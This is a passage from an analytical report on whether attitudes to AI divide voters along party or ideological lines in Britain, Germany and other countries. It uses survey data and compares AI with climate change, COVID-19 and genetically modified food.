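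Much of the political difference on facial recognition came from a second dimension, from libertarian to authoritarian. The most authoritarian third rated its net benefit at 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the most libertarian third. Authoritarians were more negative about driverless cars, at −0.9 compared with −0.4 for libertarians. British voters therefore have no general authoritarian or libertarian position on AI. In the United States, where social and economic views are closely linked, such disagreements would more easily become gaps between the parties.

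The British left and right hardly differed on regulation. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right chose laws that ban some uses and guide the rest. By the formula given earlier, that gap gives an *r* of 0.07, which excludes the third of people in the political middle. Digital skills and household income predicted the answer better than politics did.

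The gap was much larger when pollsters asked about a more familiar kind of policy. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* reports that 55% to 58% of people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green supported a tax on work done by AI, compared with 38% of Conservative voters and 34% of voters for the right-wing populist party Reform UK. People were probably drawing on their views about tax, much as Americans seem to have drawn on their views about government when asked about a federal AI agency.

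British politicians have given voters mixed signals on AI. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* describes them as divided over whether to speed up its use or address worries about jobs, misinformation and privacy. According to Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, worried voters who leave Labour tend to go to the Greens if they still trust the state to act and to Reform UK if they don't. They may be leaving for reasons other than AI, but worried voters moving both left and right would add little to a left-right gap.

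### Germany

Germany shows how comparing only two parties can hide a division. YouGov surveyed 1,001 German adults in September and October 2025. The table, from YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025), groups them by their vote in that year's election.

| Party | Feel negative about AI | Put regulation first | Put free development first | Don't know which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
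| Greens | 22% | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 28% | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 27% | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| AfD (far right) | 37% | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Voters for the main centre-left and centre-right parties gave almost the same answers on worry and regulation. The clearest contrast was between Green and AfD voters. AfD voters were the most negative about AI and the least likely to put regulation first, the same combination as among American Republicans in 2023. But few of them wanted AI companies left alone, and they differed from Green voters mainly in being more unsure. The party groups ranged from 103 to 227 people, so differences of less than about ten points mean little.

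*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* reports a March 2024 survey of about 1,800 people each in Germany and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important it was for an AI service to have measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content. Ratings were 0.10 points lower in Germany and 0.04 points lower in the United States for each step to the right on a seven-point political scale.

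Only the German figure was distinguishable from zero, and the two countries did not differ significantly. The coefficients are about 0.07 and 0.04 standard deviations, so ideology explained less than 1% of the variance in either country. The estimates may be slightly low because the regression also controlled for supporting the Greens or the Democrats. Gender mattered more than ideology in the American sample, where women's ratings were 0.69 points higher than men's and the predicted gap between the most liberal and most conservative Americans was 0.24 points.

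### Comparisons across many countries

In the broadest test, neither ideology nor trust in government predicted support for AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, asking how far they agreed that AI requires regulation.

They then chose between pairs of invented regulatory plans. Each plan put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and was either national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it put safety first.

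Social position made more difference than ideology, which hardly affected these choices. Safety's advantage was about 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. Attitudes to AI in these countries may differ more by class than by ideology.

Two features of the analysis could hide a link between ideology and attitudes to AI. It pools the seven countries, so if the left worries more in one country and the right worries more in another, the differences could cancel out. The regression on general support also holds perceived risk constant, which would remove any effect that ideology has by making people more or less afraid of AI.

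Living in a country that is racing to lead in AI evidently does not make most people put innovation first. Safety's advantage over innovation was among the largest in the United States, a leader in AI, while in China it was too small to be statistically significant.

Pew's survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025 found a strong left-right division on a different question, whether people trust the United States to regulate AI. The table shows some of the results from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

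| Country | Left | Right | Ideological gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15% | 53% | 38 |
| United States | 31% | 56% | 25 |
| Spain | 21% | 45% | 24 |
| Britain | 29% | 46% | 17 |
| Germany | 24% | 41% | 17 |
| Turkey | 30% | 16% | 14, reversed |

People were mostly judging the United States, where Trump had recently returned to office, rather than the dangers of AI. In every other country surveyed, people with a favourable view of the United States were more likely to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view trusted it, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The American partisan gap in trust therefore has close parallels abroad, but these are no better evidence than the American gap that left and right divide over AI risk.

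Poushter and colleagues report that concern itself differed by age, gender, education and internet use. The age gap was large in some countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United States, the figures were 54% and 47%.

### Is the link weaker where parties say little?

AI was not a prominent issue in the 2024 European Parliament campaigns, according to Goldmann and Weissenbach (2025). In *New Issue, Old Topics?*, they examined party manifestos from Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland and interviewed members of the parliament. Left-leaning parties stressed regulation and effects on society, and right-leaning parties stressed economic opportunity, but they broadly agreed on principles such as transparency.

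Ideology mattered at least as much in Germany as in the United States that spring, whereas it should have mattered less if silence from parties kept the link weak. This is a poor test, though, because American leaders were also sending mixed signals then. A European survey from September 2026 that compared left and right would be more useful, since American leaders had become much more vocal by that time.

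Parties may have good reason to stay quiet. The statements about AI that Battiston and colleagues tested changed people's policy preferences, but also made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. A politician who raised AI could therefore persuade people on policy without gaining many activists.

European voters have not always followed their leaders, even when those leaders agreed with each other. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, national and EU leaders favoured more investment in AI and less regulation of it. Later that year, between 55% and 73% of people in seven EU countries put effective regulation ahead of free development, according to YouGov's *European Political Monthly*.

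Low attention to AI could also explain a weak link between left-right position and attitudes to AI in Europe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* found in April 2026 that about a quarter to a third of respondents answered "don't know" to each of several questions about AI. But people who give neutral answers don't necessarily lack an opinion. In YouGov's German survey, 38% felt neither positive nor negative about AI and only 3% did not know.

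The rise in worry on the American left in 2026 has no clear parallel abroad. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a national rise after a series of warnings about AI's risks, but that rise could have come from the left, the right or both. The British left's greater wariness in 2025 suggests that liberals' fears need not depend on an American president. In Germany, however, the most negative voters were on the far right, so worry about AI does not seem to be inherently left-wing.

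### Climate change

Climate change took more than a decade to become a thoroughly partisan issue in the United States. In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so, according to *A Widening Gap* (2008) by the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright. On a different question, whether the federal government should do more about climate change, the gap between the parties was 56 points by March 2026.

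Party leaders also moved apart gradually. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits. In 2008 John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, still proposed a cap on emissions. A year later, only eight Republicans in the House voted for a bill to create such a cap.

Voters had therefore begun to sort while Republican leaders were still divided. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that Republican voters reacted against the Democrats they heard in the news. Coverage contained many messages from Democrats who wanted action, such as Al Gore, and far fewer from Republican sceptics. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Republicans could become less worried about AI because Democrats talk about its risks, whatever Republican leaders say.

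Party coalitions helped maintain the division over climate change. Environmental groups worked mainly with Democrats, while oil and coal companies had closer ties to Republicans. The usual ways of framing the issue also fitted old arguments, since most proposals meant more regulation or higher energy prices. Salience explains less, because few voters have ever called climate change their most important issue. Low salience may slow sorting, but it evidently can't prevent it once leaders and allied groups take sides.

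### COVID-19

Opinion on COVID-19 sorted by party within weeks. In a Marist poll for NPR and PBS in early February 2020, about seven in ten people in each party said the coronavirus was a real threat. By mid-March, 76% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans said so. That July, 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans told Pew it was a major threat to public health. That 39-point gap gives an *r* of 0.41, the same as for gun violence in 2026.

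Leaders were sending opposing signals by then. Trump played down the danger in February and early March, and at a rally he called Democrats' criticism of his response "their new hoax". Democrats in Congress stressed the threat to health and workers, while Republicans talked more about China and help for businesses. Almost everyone was paying attention to the disease, so leaders had an audience at once, unlike with climate change. Organised groups had no long-standing positions on the disease, so party coalitions are a poor explanation for the speed of the change.

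In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Merkley and colleagues found no Canadian members of parliament from any party playing down the pandemic in its early months. They also found little sign that the party Canadians supported affected how seriously they took it. The pandemic got a lot of attention in both Canada and the United States, but only American leaders disagreed about the danger.

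This is strong evidence for elite cues, but Democrats and Republicans also differed in other ways. Democrats were more likely to live in the big cities where the disease spread first, and Republicans may have felt safer because they trusted the president. Republicans may feel safer about AI in 2026 for the same reason.

### Genetically modified food

Unease about genetically modified food was widespread in the United States but hardly partisan. In 2014, 57% of adults told Pew that such food was generally unsafe to eat. In 2016, about four in ten Democrats and four in ten Republicans told Pew it was worse for health than other food.

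Most people had given genetically modified food little thought. In a 2013 Rutgers University survey, about half said they knew very little or nothing about it. Party leaders rarely argued over it. In 2016 Congress passed a mandatory labeling law with votes from both parties, and President Obama signed it. Farming and biotechnology companies had allies in both parties, especially in farm states.

The arguments also had broad appeal. Some people distrusted large seed companies, while others disliked interfering with nature or wanted to know what they were feeding their children. None of these concerns is clearly Democratic or Republican.

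All four explanations therefore predict weak sorting on genetically modified food, so we can't use this case to decide which is right. It does show that widespread worry about a technology can last for years without becoming partisan.

### Which issue does AI resemble?

The table compares AI with the three earlier issues. The gaps come from different questions about danger or harm, so only large differences between the gaps mean much.

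| Issue and date | Public attention | Signals from party leaders | Allied groups | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, 1997 | Low | Mixed | Taking sides | A few points |
| Climate change, 2008 | Fairly low | Increasingly opposed | Mostly on opposite sides | About 35 |
| COVID-19, mid-March 2020 | Very high | Opposed | No settled positions | 36 |
| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Low | Few | Allies in both parties | About 0 |
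| AI, 2023 | Low | Mostly shared in Congress | Divided within each party | 13, Republicans more worried |
| AI, September 2026 | Higher, but few voters' top issue | Clearer, but Republicans split | Divided within each party | Up to 24, Democrats more worried |

These examples are few and were not chosen at random. People study climate change and COVID-19 partly because those issues divided the parties so sharply, and researchers often cite genetically modified food because it did not. Many other new technologies probably never attracted enough interest for anyone to measure a party gap. The examples therefore show that an issue can divide the parties or fail to, but not how often either happens.

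In 2023, public attitudes to AI most resembled attitudes to genetically modified food. Many people were uneasy, few thought about it much, and Democrats and Republicans in Congress held joint hearings. But the parties' voters were already 30 points apart on federal regulation of AI, which made the comparison imperfect. That gap was more like the one on climate policy, where opinions about the danger mix with opinions about government.

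The partisan gap over COVID-19 opened mainly because Republicans became less worried, as the share of them who saw a real threat fell by about 30 points in six weeks. By September 2026, the debate over AI resembled the one over COVID-19 in some ways, with warnings filling the news and President Trump again using the word "hoax". But conservatives had not become noticeably less afraid of extinction from AI, and several prominent Republicans had contradicted Trump.

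Climate change fits better. Between 1997 and 2008, the partisan gap widened mostly because Democrats became more convinced that warming had begun, while Republican opinion moved less. The ideological gap on extinction from AI likewise came almost entirely from liberals changing their views. In both cases, voters moved apart while Republican leaders still disagreed among themselves.

AI may not follow the same course, however. The heads of several leading AI companies have called for slower development of AI, whereas oil companies did not ask the world to slow oil production. Those AI companies have also sought allies in both parties. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests comparing AI with nuclear energy, where people's views on regulation respond strongly to perceived risk and dramatic events. A serious AI accident could alarm both Democrats and Republicans, though this agreement might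 not last once their leaders began to argue about who was to blame.
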